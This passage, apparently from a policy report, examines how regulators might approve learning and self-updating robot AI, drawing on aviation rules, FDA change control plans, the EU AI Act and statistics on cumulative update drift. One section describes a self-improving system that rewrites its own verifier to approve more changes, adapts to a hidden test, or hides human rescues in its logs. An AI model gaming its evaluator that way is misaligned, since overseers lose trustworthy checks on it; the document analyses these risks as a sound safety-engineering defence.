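"Learning AI" keeps changing in operation. Since nobody can qualify each version, the designer has to assure the learning process itself or build the assurance into the environment where the system operates. The FAA worries that such a system may learn something anomalous or inaccurate and weaken its original safety profile. It suggests that new regulations might be needed, for example to require active monitoring or recurrent certification. For now the FAA gives learning AI a lower priority, and in 2024 it expected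 research on it to stay at the earliest stage for more than three years.

The FAA's position is therefore that nobody has yet shown how to assure a system that learns in service, which leaves open whether it can be done. A robot maker could reasonably try sooner than an aircraft maker, because a bolted-down arm, unlike an aircraft, can stop safely in a third of a second.

### Where the aviation rules stand

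On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07. It sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the high-risk requirements of the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA's replies were still pending in September, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, and Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* gave its date as 2026.

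EASA also released a new draft of its guidance in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and "advanced automation" (Level 3), in which the human user may be remote or absent. Neither addition permits a system to keep learning in service. For example, a developer can use reinforcement learning to train a controller in a simulator, freeze it and then submit it for approval.

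The joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write technical standards for aviation, is stricter still. Slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe a first issue limited to offline supervised learning, meaning training on labelled examples before use. They explain that it excludes online learning to limit risk. Once deployed, a model counts as ordinary software, "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified.

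The first issue also limits how much can depend on the model. Aviation engineers grade each function from A to E by the harm its failure could do, with A for catastrophic and E for no safety effect. The draft goes no higher than C, the grade for "major" failures, so a designer can't use it for a model whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic, even if the model never changes. Aviation therefore doesn't treat freezing a model as enough to make it safe, but advocates of freezing robots sometimes leave this limit out when they cite aviation.

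The committee received about 1,800 comments on its first ballot and aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. The FAA meanwhile works case by case. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* reports that the agency prefers building from concrete examples to regulating every possibility up front. Aviation therefore gives robot regulators a clear principle to copy, but not yet a finished procedure.

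### The case against locking

The best-known argument against freezing a certified system comes from medicine. In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, published in *Science*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) examined what they called the update problem, which is whether a regulator should require an approved medical algorithm to stay locked or let it keep learning. At the time, the algorithms that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared were typically locked. Babic and colleagues argued that regulators should focus on continuous monitoring and risk management, because the risks of a locked algorithm also change.

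One such risk is covariate shift, a change in the mix of inputs. The warehouse arm faces it when a supplier switches from plain cardboard to glossy boxes. Another is concept drift, in which the same input comes to require a different response. If a customer packs heavier goods into identical boxes, a grip that used to hold them will drop some. Babic and colleagues also warned about instability, where a tiny difference between two patients leads to very different results. Locking doesn't fix that, because an unstable algorithm is already unstable when it is approved.

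Suppose the arm handles 1,000 boxes a day and drops 2% of them, or 20. A year later, a fifth of the boxes are glossy, and it drops 20% of those. It now drops 40 glossy boxes and 16 plain ones a day, 56 in all. The number of boxes that might land on a foot has nearly tripled, even though the software hasn't changed since the assessor approved it.

The argument shows that a frozen model's risk can still change, but not that further learning would reduce it. The argument also applies less readily to robots than to medicine. A doctor usually reviews a diagnostic algorithm's output before it affects the patient and can disregard a strange result, while a learned controller's commands go to the motors with only the safeguards to stop them.

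To deal with drift, the FAA requires the developer of a frozen model to consider the full range of conditions the product will meet over its life. If conditions move outside that range, the aircraft's continued operational safety programme handles the change. This works in aviation because airlines inspect aircraft on a schedule and report faults. But the warehouse manager who moved the packing table didn't report it to anyone. Freezing a model is riskier in a workplace like that, unless somebody also pays for monitoring.

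### What robots gain from their own experience

In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported on π∗0.6, a vision-language-action model that learns from its own attempts at a task. Robots running the model folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes for a factory and made espresso drinks with a professional machine. On some of the hardest tasks, this learning more than doubled the robots' successes per hour and roughly halved their failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

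The robots made these large gains after the company retrained their model on attempts they had collected, including some in which people corrected their mistakes by remote control. Because the gains didn't come from robots changing themselves while they worked, a maker could test the retrained model before the robots returned to work. The results are therefore a strong argument against freezing a model permanently, but not against requiring a test after each retraining.

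Luo, Xu and colleagues came closer to in-service learning with HIL-SERL, a method that updates a robot's controller while the robot practices on the real machine. The tasks included fitting parts to a motherboard, assembling a timing belt and flipping an object in a pan. After 1 to 2.5 hours of practice, the robots succeeded nearly every time. On average, they succeeded twice as often as robots trained only to imitate demonstrations and worked 1.8 times as fast. A person watched the practice and took over when it was going wrong, and a warehouse would have to pay for that supervision.

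The gains may also be narrow. Zhou and colleagues point out that in the USB plug test, the robot was trained and evaluated on the same task, with only the plug's starting position changed. Some of the gain in speed may come from faster swings, which would need a larger scanner zone.

A newer method, RLT, might suit a regulator better. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, RLT leaves the large model frozen and trains a small controller to refine the model's proposed movements while staying close to them. If the refinement went wrong, the maker could delete the controller and return to the approved model, which would help with the European duty of correction. The maker would still have to assess the two parts together, because even a small adjustment at the wrong moment can make the robot hit someone.

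### What further learning can break

A neural network stores all its skills in the same weights. Training it to lift tins changes some of the weights it also uses to lift boxes, and unless the training includes boxes too, nothing corrects those changes. The network can then get worse at lifting boxes, which engineers call forgetting. The usual remedies are to mix old examples into the new training, put new skills in separate modules, or penalise changes to the weights that earlier skills depend on most.

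These remedies were designed to preserve skills, and they don't always preserve safety. Coursey and colleagues (2026) tested learners in simulated tasks whose conditions kept changing. According to Zhou and colleagues, they found that reducing forgetting did not reliably preserve safe behaviour, and that stronger penalties for unsafe behaviour could lower task success. Because the tests were simulated, it is unknown how often real robots would lose safe habits this way, but there is a plausible reason to expect it. The warehouse arm might learn to slow down when people are near, then practise for a month of nights in an empty building, where slowing down brings it no reward. It could lose the habit while its success rate rises, and counting the boxes it moved would not reveal the loss.

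Josifovski and colleagues (2025) combine safe reinforcement learning with a penalty on changes to important weights. In robot experiments, their method adapted to new conditions with less forgetting and kept the average cost of unsafe behaviour under control. However, a limit on average cost gives weak protection to a person standing next to the robot, because single violations can still happen. The cost also has to measure the actual hazard.

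A maker can check for forgetting by retesting, but this is slow. If a skill falls from 95% success to 85%, the old version would succeed about 19 times in 20 attempts and the new one about 17, a difference that could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall by comparing the two versions, the maker needs about 140 attempts with each. If the arm has 20 approved tasks and each attempt takes a minute, testing one new version takes almost 47 hours of robot time. A maker could tolerate that four times a year but could not do it for an arm that changes every few minutes, so supporters of in-service learning have to rely on the limits around the arm instead.

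### An evaluator that the robot can't change

The October 2026 survey by Zhou and colleagues gives the most careful account of how in-service learning might be kept trustworthy. They don't want learning to stop, and they look forward to robots that evolve in the real world without human intervention. But they would never let a robot change its safety rules or the final judge of its progress.

They divide a self-improving robot into the part that does tasks and the procedure that improves it. That procedure, written Φ, has three stages:

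Φ = (Adapt, Train, Ver)

Adapt rewrites prompts, skills and other code around the model. Train changes the model's weights. Ver checks each proposed change and accepts or rejects it. In the more ambitious designs, Φ can also rewrite its own stages, including Ver.

If Ver judged changes to itself, it could learn to satisfy its own standard without getting any better. Suppose the arm's Ver accepts any change that increases boxes per hour without setting off the scanner. A revised Ver that ignored the scanner's records would approve more changes and count them all as successes. Zhou and colleagues therefore allow only an independent evaluator, E, to judge changes to Ver. E consists of a set of tasks and a scoring rule that Φ can't read, train on or modify.

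Keeping E outside is necessary but not enough, and they list several ways the evaluation can still go wrong. Each score gives the robot a hint about the test. After enough rounds, it may have adapted to the test without ever seeing it, so the final judgement needs fresh tests or a statistical correction. If the log leaves out the moments when a person took over, a robot that needed rescuing looks as if it was safe by itself. The log also has to separate the commands the controller proposed from those the robot carried out, because frequent corrections by a filter can hide an unsafe controller.

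A good score on E doesn't authorise the robot to use what it has learned when people are nearby, either. Zhou and colleagues treat release as a separate decision, much like a gate, which needs evidence for the intended conditions and for the whole combination of model, sensors, monitor and backup controller. A regulator who adopted their scheme in full would let robots practise and propose changes by themselves, but not use every change as soon as they made it.

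They also show how risk builds up. If δₖ is a valid upper limit on the chance of a safety violation in round *k*, then over *K* rounds

Pr(at least one violation) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K

If a robot learns once a day and the risk from each round is limited to 1 in 10,000, the limit on the total risk after three years is about 11%. The true risk may be much lower, but a maker who can vouch only for single rounds has promised very little about the robot's safety over its working life. The limits also have to stay valid as the robot and its surroundings change.

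This account raises a problem for the FAA's idea of assuring the learning itself. An assessor can examine what a fixed learning method could produce. But if the robot may also revise its method, then after the first revision it is using one the assessor never examined. A certificate for in-service learning would therefore have to fix Φ and let only the skills change. Zhou and colleagues found almost no proofs that cover anything broader. A method by Fulton and Platzer (2019) keeps its safety proof through successive updates, but only for a defined family of models and controllers, and only if the candidates include an accurate model of the world.

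### Where the three sides part

The table compares what each policy would do about five changes at the warehouse or in a kitchen.

| Event | Frozen model | Gated updates | In-service learning inside fixed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier switches to glossy boxes | More drops until the maker wins a new approval | More drops until the next release | The arm may adapt within days |
| Training favours a swing of 1.5 m/s | No change after approval | A speed test should catch it | The filter cuts the swing to 1 m/s |
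| Practice wears away the habit of slowing near people | No change after approval | Tests catch it if they include people | The scanner still stops the arm, but nobody notices the loss |
| The arm starts lifting heavier tins | No new skill, though a person may still hand it a tin | Tests catch it if the maker thought of tins | The filter may allow too much speed for the brakes |
| A kitchen robot learns to pass knives blade first | Only if it did so at approval | Tests catch it if somebody thought of knives | No motion limit stops it |

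People who would allow in-service learning tend to have the second event in mind, which a filter can handle whatever the robot has learned. Their opponents are thinking of the knife, where motion limits don't help and models still make too many mistakes to serve as a boundary. Both are right about their own example, because fixed limits are good enough only when a robot's serious harms all come from where it moves, how fast and with what load, and sensors check each of these. A fenced palletising arm comes close to meeting those conditions, but a household robot falls far short.

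The FAA asks why the backup system in such safeguards isn't the main system if it can guarantee safety. The warehouse arm's backup keeps people safe by stopping the arm, so it can't do the arm's job of moving boxes. The question is harder for a robot that looks after a frail person, because stopping halfway through helping someone out of a chair may be the most dangerous thing it could do. The limits alone can't keep that person safe, so the learned behaviour has to be good.

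The sides also disagree about what happens to a robot that stays the same. Those who favour freezing regard change in the model as the main danger and change in the workplace as a matter for maintenance. Babic and colleagues would reply that the workplace changes whether or not anyone approves it. The example of the glossy boxes supports them, but it doesn't establish that robots should learn in service. The arm learns from frequent events, such as dropped boxes, but has few near misses with people to learn from, and those matter most. Adapting to changes in the boxes may not make it any safer around people.

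Gated updates seem the best default on present evidence. They can deliver the gains reported for π∗0.6, and they let the maker respond to drift, which a frozen model does not allow. Forgetting can be detected at a gate but is very hard to detect without one. There is a case for in-service learning in enclosed cells, where the large model stays frozen and only a small controller adapts. Freezing makes most sense where conditions change slowly and a failure could kill someone.

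How well a gate works depends on its speed. If a new version needs fourteen months of assessment, customers will in effect run a frozen robot, with the drift that comes from not updating it. The gate does little more than record what the robot has learned if the maker releases a new version every night after a ten-minute automatic test.

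## Which changes can a regulator approve in advance?

A regulator can speed up approval by authorising some updates before the maker has built them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices through the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The maker submits this plan with its application to sell the device, listing the changes it expects to make and the tests each one must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without applying again. Most of this method would also suit a robot arm.

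### The law behind the plans

Makers of medical devices normally need a new application for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. § 360e-4), they don't need one if the change is consistent with a plan the FDA has already authorised. The FDA proposed this approach in a discussion paper in April 2019, and Congress made it law in December 2022.

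The FDA may authorise a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes, so a maker can't get approval for an unsafe or ineffective device by promising to improve it. If the warehouse arm were a medical device, it would have to be safe with the model installed on the day of approval, even if a better model was due the following month.

Section 515C also limits how planned changes can affect later products. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, known as the predicate. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of the 1,430 AI devices on the FDA's list at the end of 2025 took this route. If the predicate has a change plan, a later applicant may compare its device only with the version that the FDA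 authorised before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, a version that no FDA reviewer had examined could become the benchmark for the next product.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA issued a new edition on 18 August 2025, according to Yoo (2025) in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP Streamlining FDA Approval for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The new edition recommends the same three parts. The guidance is not binding, but a maker who departs from it has to persuade the FDA that another approach satisfies the law.

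### Which changes qualify

In the description of modifications, the maker lists a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. Every change must aim to maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA considers three kinds of change generally suitable, and each has a rough equivalent for the warehouse arm.

| Kind of change | Medical example | Equivalent for the arm |
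|---|---|---|
| Better measured performance | Retraining on new data of the same type from the same patient population | Retraining on more boxes to reduce drops |
| New inputs or compatible equipment | Accepting images from another make of scanner | Accepting images from another camera |
| Some changes in use | Retraining for a subgroup of patients that the approval already covers | Retraining for glossy boxes |

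The device must stay within its intended use. In general, it should also stay within its indications for use, which specify the condition it addresses and the patients it is for. The FDA sets these limits because it would find it difficult to judge in advance whether a device would remain safe and effective in a new use. The same applies to the warehouse arm if its maker wants it to handle tins of paint as well. Nobody knows which tests the new model should have to pass until somebody has analysed the hazards of handling the tins.

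The maker must also state whether people or software will carry out each change. The FDA will consider automatic changes, including continuous learning, so a US medical device could in principle learn in service under an authorised plan. But the FDA treats automatic changes as more complex, suggests that makers define boundaries for them, and advises makers to discuss them with reviewers before applying. Aviation regulators don't yet offer a comparable route.

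A maker can plan the same change for every device or different changes for different hospitals or patients. For local changes, the plan should explain which local conditions justify them, and the labelling should describe the version in use at each site. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for patients with a particular disorder, then installs the new model only at the sites where it applies. Low winter sun coming through a warehouse's loading door might also justify a local model. However, the maker would have to test and keep track of a separate model for each warehouse that gets its own.

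### How the maker builds and tests an update

The modification protocol has four components, and the maker has to link each planned change to specific methods in all four.

The first is data management. Training and test data should represent the patients and places the device is for. Developers must not have access to the test data, which should generally come from different sites than the training data. If the maker reuses a test set, it should explain how it will keep its developers from learning too much about the test from the results. For the warehouse arm, this would mean testing on boxes from warehouses that supplied no training data.

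The retraining component identifies which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data, a set date or signs of drift. A maker that plans to change the network's architecture, for example by adding layers, also has to justify that change.

For the performance evaluation, the maker chooses the measurements, statistical methods and pass marks in advance. It compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version, which helps reveal a gradual decline. Where software drives hardware, the maker must also test the effect on the hardware, which is the most important provision for a robot. The maker could replay recorded camera images through a new model to see which movements it would command, but would need to test a physical arm to see how a heavier load affects its braking.

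The update procedures describe how the maker installs the new version, informs users, checks afterwards that safety features such as alarms still work, and monitors performance. The FDA also asks whether users can decline an update and whether the maker has criteria for going back to an earlier version.

### Adding up the effects

In the impact assessment, the maker compares the original device with versions that each contain one change. The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the planned tests control those risks. The maker also assesses how the changes affect one another and their cumulative effect.

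This last step can expose a problem that separate tests miss. Suppose the warehouse arm drops 2% of the 1,000 boxes it moves each day, and its maker plans to shorten the pauses between lifts. The updated arm still drops 2%, so it passes a test that allows drop rates up to 2%. But it now moves 1,300 boxes a day and drops 26 instead of 20. To keep the number at 20, the maker would have to lower the permitted drop rate to about 1.5%.

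### One change inside the plan and one outside it

The FDA illustrates the boundary with hypothetical software for intensive care. The software analyses signals such as blood pressure and heart rhythm, and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. The authorised plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) does not fall more than a fixed margin below the original's.

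In the first scenario, the maker retrains the model as planned. False alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within the margin. The maker updates the labelling, informs users, records the change and releases the new version without applying to the FDA.

In the second scenario, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate as before, but the maker discovers that it can also predict instability before it begins and wants to add this to the device's indications for use. That requires a new application, even though the model seems to have improved, because the plan contained no methods for testing predictions. A false prediction could lead doctors to treat a patient who doesn't need treatment.

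A robot's unplanned abilities are harder to control than those of the monitoring software. The software's new ability has little effect until the maker turns it into an alarm, but an arm that has unexpectedly learned to lift tins may lift the next one that comes down the conveyor. A plan for a robot therefore needs tests for what it should leave alone, as well as for the work it should do.

### When an update misses its criteria

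If an update fails its evaluation, the maker must record the failure and must not release the change. The maker may repeat the test only if a root-cause analysis shows that the failure was unrelated to the plan. A loose cable on a test camera would probably qualify. Repeating a failed test until the model passed would defeat the purpose of fixing the pass mark in advance.

A change that the plan allows can still require a new application if the maker has to test it differently. In another scenario for the ventilator software, the maker has to use a different reference standard, the source of the correct answers for judging the model, so the FDA would require one. The FDA would generally also require a new application for a change to the plan itself.

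A maker who doesn't follow the plan is generally selling what US law calls an adulterated and misbranded device. The FDA can respond with measures such as seizing the products or seeking an injunction. Skipping a planned change, or submitting a new application for it instead, doesn't break the plan.

### How many devices have a plan

Most new AI medical devices don't have a plan for changes that the regulator has approved in advance. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 2024. The consultancy Innolitics has published counts for later periods, including one in its *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026).

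| Period | New AI devices | With a plan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 168 | 28 | 17% |
| 2025 | 295 | 30 | 10% |
| April to June 2026 | 86 | 12 | 14% |

The counts come from different researchers, so the fall after 2024 may partly reflect different methods. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who also found that most makers don't use the plans and called this a "missed opportunity" to improve devices. Makers still bring changes to the FDA one at a time. In the second quarter of 2026, the FDA cleared 12 applications of a type makers use to change their own devices, according to Innolitics. Some of these changes affected the model's outputs or which patients it was for.

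Of the 28 plans from 2024, 15 were for radiology devices, 4 for neurology and 3 for anaesthesiology. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The maker retrained the model, which then had to meet the original statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) and perform no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients. No patient could appear in both the training and test data. The model stays fixed between releases, so this is a gated update. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* describes most FDA-cleared radiology AI as locked in the same sense.

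It is unclear whether any authorised plan covers a robot, because the 2024 count sorts the plans by medical speciality and doesn't separate surgical robots from software that reads scans. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, recommends plans particularly for moderate- and high-risk technologies. It warns that without well-designed plans, regulation could delay patients' access to improvements.

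The idea is also spreading to other countries. The FDA published joint principles with the Canadian and British regulators in 2023, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised its own principles for regulators that want to adopt the plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* notes that the forum's document doesn't address non-software changes. This is a serious gap for robots because a new gripper can change the hazards as much as a new model can.

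### The AI Act's version

The European Union's AI Act has a shorter version of the same idea. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines such a modification as a change the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

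Article 43(4) also covers systems that keep learning after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

The law is much less clear about how to write that description. Annex IV of the Act requires a detailed account of the changes and of the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant. But according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act doesn't specify how much detail is enough. One provider might specify which weights may change and which tests the retrained system must pass, which would be close to an American plan. Another might write only that retraining "may improve performance". That would give an assessor almost nothing to check, yet the provider could still argue that it had planned every later update.

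### Does the AI Act's rule reach machinery?

Article 43 of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to high-risk AI in machines. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744, 2026) leaves only a few of the Act's provisions applicable to such AI: Article 6(1), on classification; Article 60a, on testing in real conditions; and Articles 102 to 112. The articles on sandboxes (supervised test schemes) can also apply once the Commission has integrated the high-risk requirements into machinery law. The list of requirements that the Commission must carry over into the Machinery Regulation doesn't include Article 43 either.

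Part of the rule might still apply indirectly. The high-risk requirements include technical documentation, which under the AI Act must describe changes the provider determined in advance. If the Commission carries this requirement over in full, a machine maker might have to describe such changes without getting the legal benefit that Article 43(4) attaches to the description.

Makers of machinery can get a similar benefit from the Machinery Regulation's exception for foreseen or planned changes. A written plan in the technical documentation would be good evidence that the maker foresaw a change, but it would not be a regulator's approval. No outsider has to read the plan for the arm with the laser scanner before the first update, and a notified body that assessed a learned detector would have no duty to review a plan for the model that moves the boxes.

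### An illustrative plan for the warehouse arm

The plan below is an illustration with invented numbers, and no authority has approved it. It follows the American structure but leaves out in-service learning.

| Part | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Allowed changes | Retraining to grip new kinds of closed cardboard box; retraining to shorten pauses between lifts; replacing the camera with a model of equal or better resolution and frame rate |
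| Fixed limits | Loads of up to 10 kg; the approved suction gripper; a top speed of 1 m/s; the approved restricted space; no changes to the scanner or the safety filter |
| Data | Test boxes from warehouses that supplied no training data, including crushed and glossy boxes |
| Tests on a physical arm | No more than 1.5% of any kind of box dropped; no more attempts to exceed 1 m/s than the original model made, with the filter's corrections counted; slowing for a moving dummy in every trial; tins and open boxes left on the conveyor |
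| Comparison | Results no worse than those of the original model or the latest release |
| Release | Approval by a named engineer; two weeks at one warehouse before any other site; a notice to every customer |
| Stopping rule | All arms go back to the last version without the fault, and releases stop, if an arm touches a person, drops more than 20 boxes a day on average over a week, or needs twice as many filter corrections as it did in the tests |

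Under this plan, the maker could respond to the supplier's switch to glossy boxes without a new assessment. It could not raise the speed to 1.5 m/s, even with excellent test results, because the scanner's zone was calculated from the old speed. If the retrained arm started lifting tins, it would fail the test, and the maker would have to correct the model or seek approval for the new task.

The test with the dummy is there to catch forgetting, which the targets for dropped boxes and speed could miss.

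The plan doesn't cover a change in the warehouse, such as a moved packing table, because its tests are based on the old layout. The maker could require customers to report such changes before installing an update, but this would work only if customers noticed the changes.

### Are the plans strict enough?

Critics often say that regulators leave too much open. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) argues that current guidance doesn't specify how makers should quantify safety and effectiveness over time. It proposes measures such as limits on the worst likely losses, with less frequent review for systems that remain stable. In the FDA's favour, a single pass mark could hardly suit both an intensive care alarm and software that sorts X-rays. Its reviewers can demand specific criteria from each maker, and if they can't resolve a plan's defects, the FDA may authorise the device only after the maker withdraws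 the plan. This defence is much weaker for the AI Act's rule, because some providers assess their own systems and no reviewer sees their plans first.

The public can also see very little. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements, but makers may leave out trade secrets. Summaries often lack other information too. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only 77 of the 168 summaries from 2024 gave any information on sex, race or ethnicity. Secrecy is easier to defend when the FDA has read the full plan than when only the maker has. A warehouse manager who buys a robot arm needs to know whether the tests included glossy boxes and people, but not how the arm was trained.

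The plans also depend heavily on the maker's honesty after approval. The maker decides whether an update fits the plan, and the FDA doesn't intend to re-examine updates that followed the plan when it reviews the maker's later applications. As a safeguard, the maker's quality system must keep the test evidence that the FDA would otherwise have received. For devices that need full premarket approval, the FDA must refuse the plan if manufacturing doesn't meet the agency's quality rules. For 510(k) devices, it can refuse for that reason only in certain cases, such as when the failure would probably create a serious risk to health. A regulator of robots could require similar records, but would also need enough inspectors to check them.

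A proposed European reform would introduce plans for approving changes to medical devices in advance, but only changes that the maker can anticipate when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* objects that makers of innovative AI often can't anticipate them. However, this limit also makes advance approval defensible, because a plan would have no suitable tests for changes that nobody had foreseen. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) praises the American plans for setting the boundaries of acceptable change beforehand instead of requiring a review of every modification.

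A maker who retrains a robot every month will be tempted to let another AI model watch recordings of its tests and pick the best version. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) examines such AI judges in medicine. It notes that the FDA's guidance on plans for changes approved in advance sets no validation thresholds for these judges, and proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any update they select. In an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the FDA (2026) suggests that makers could run modified devices through the original benchmarks again, but doesn't settle what evidence is needed for an update that an AI judge selected.

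For the warehouse arm, the equivalent would be a physical test in which independent sensors measure speed and count dropped boxes, so the result wouldn't depend on a model's assessment of a video. A household robot is harder to test this way, because whether it handed over a knife safely depends on the blade, the person and the situation. Until makers can test such judgements reliably, a regulator has good reason to leave them out of any plan it approves in advance.

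## How can a series of small updates be kept from adding up to an unsafe robot?

An update can pass every test in its plan and still leave the robot slightly worse. Suppose the maker of the warehouse arm accepts any new version whose success rate is at most one percentage point below that of the version it replaces. The original arm moves 98% of its boxes without dropping them. If ten updates in a row pass but each lowers the rate by the full point, the arm moves only 88% successfully and drops 120 boxes a day instead of 20.

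In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) call this kind of decline bio-creep, a term from drug trials. A non-inferiority test checks that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. If each new drug becomes the standard for the next, the margins add up. The risk is greater with software, because makers can change it far more quickly and easily than a drug.

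### Comparing a new version with the right predecessor

Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated six approval policies for medical software that classifies patients as ill or healthy. A new version was acceptable if it was no more than 5 points worse than its reference in either sensitivity or specificity, and better in at least one. In the first simulation, each new version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from version to version. Each version was therefore acceptable compared with its predecessor, but both measures declined over time. In the second simulation, versions improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement.

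The table gives the final sensitivity, followed in brackets by the highest average number of bad approvals in a window of fifteen rounds. An approval was bad if the new version was unacceptable compared with any version approved before it.

| Approval policy | Steady decline | Rise, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 78.8% (0) | 69.7% (0) |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% (15) |
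| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% (1.18) | 80.1% (0.02) |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% (0.06) | 74.9% (6.3) |
| Compare with all approved versions, fixed error budget | 77.8% (0) | 79.9% (0) |
| Compare with all approved versions, budget grows with proven gains | 77.7% (0) | 79.9% (0) |

Comparing each new version only with the latest one allowed the steady slide. Comparing it with the original stopped that slide but did badly in the second simulation, because a version could lose most of its predecessors' gains and still look acceptable next to the weak original. The arm's maker would have the same problem if updates cut the share of boxes dropped from 2% to 0.5% and a later update brought it back to 2%.

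Feng, Emerson and Simon therefore favour the last two policies, which compare each candidate with every version approved so far. The FDA recommends a less complete check, comparing each candidate with both the original and the latest version. For the arm, the comparison with the original matters most for safety measures, because the original is the version whose hazards somebody assessed.

### "No significant difference" is not enough

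A maker might instead release every version that isn't significantly worse than the old one. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) warns that this is not the same as showing non-inferiority, and that the difference is large when there are few trials. Suppose the old version drops 1 box in 50 and the new one drops 6 in 50. A standard two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.11, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the maker would release the new version even though it dropped six times as many boxes. This rule lets more updates through when the maker runs fewer trials.

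A non-inferiority test instead puts the burden of proof on the maker, who has to show that the new version is within the margin. If the evidence is too weak, the existing model stays in place. The same work sets a separate limit for each slice, or defined group of cases. For the arm, crushed boxes and glossy boxes could be two slices, so that gains on one couldn't offset losses on the other.

### Spending an error budget

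Even a proper test sometimes passes a harmful update. If it passes 5% of them, and the maker submits twenty over the arm's life, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An error budget limits this overall chance. The simplest kind, a Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% equally among the twenty tests. Each test may then pass only 0.25% of harmful updates, and the chance that any of the twenty gets through falls to just under 5%.

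A stricter test also fails more good updates. Suppose the original robot succeeds with 98% of boxes, and the test must show that an update is less than one percentage point worse. With about 2,400 boxes for each version, an equally good update has an 80% chance of passing at the 5% level, but only a 37% chance at the 0.25% level. At the stricter level, even an update that cut dropped boxes from 2% to 1.5% would fail about one time in eight. To give the equally good update an 80% chance again, the maker needs about 5,200 boxes for each version, which is more than five days' work for one arm.

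Feng, Emerson and Simon soften this by limiting errors over a moving window. In their simulations, they allowed at most 0.2 bad approvals on average in any fifteen rounds. Each new test uses part of this error allowance, and the maker gets that part back once the test has left the window. The more generous version also adds to the allowance whenever an update is shown to be better than the last proven improvement.

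The main drawback is then that improvements arrive later. When a simulated developer kept retraining on more and more data, every policy that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 95%. Averaged over the whole run, sensitivity was 92.2% if every update was allowed and 82.5% under the fixed budget. With no updates it would have stayed at 57.4%, so even slow updating was far better than none in that case.

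The budgets failed in a simulation where changing conditions kept switching whether the old or new version performed better. The fixed-budget policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the model that never changed. A robot arm's maker could have the same problem if it tested a model in June that does poorly in low winter sun. Feng, Emerson and Simon also concede that no automatic policy can control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of improvement. They suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with the automatic policy running in between. That seems right for robots too, and a review would be a good time to decide whether the original model is still the best reference.

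### When updates share a test set

This arithmetic assumes that each test uses new data. Makers often reuse test data because good data is expensive, and they then learn a little about what the test contains from every result.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), four of the six from the FDA, showed in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* that harmful updates can get through even when the developer learns only whether each change passed. Their simulated developer began with the best possible model, so every change was for the worse, and tried fifty changes on the same 100 test cases. Whenever one passed, it pushed further in the same direction. With an ordinary test each time, at least one inferior version got through in 75% of runs. Measured accuracy rose by at least 0.02 on a standard scale that runs to 1, while true accuracy fell by 0.025.

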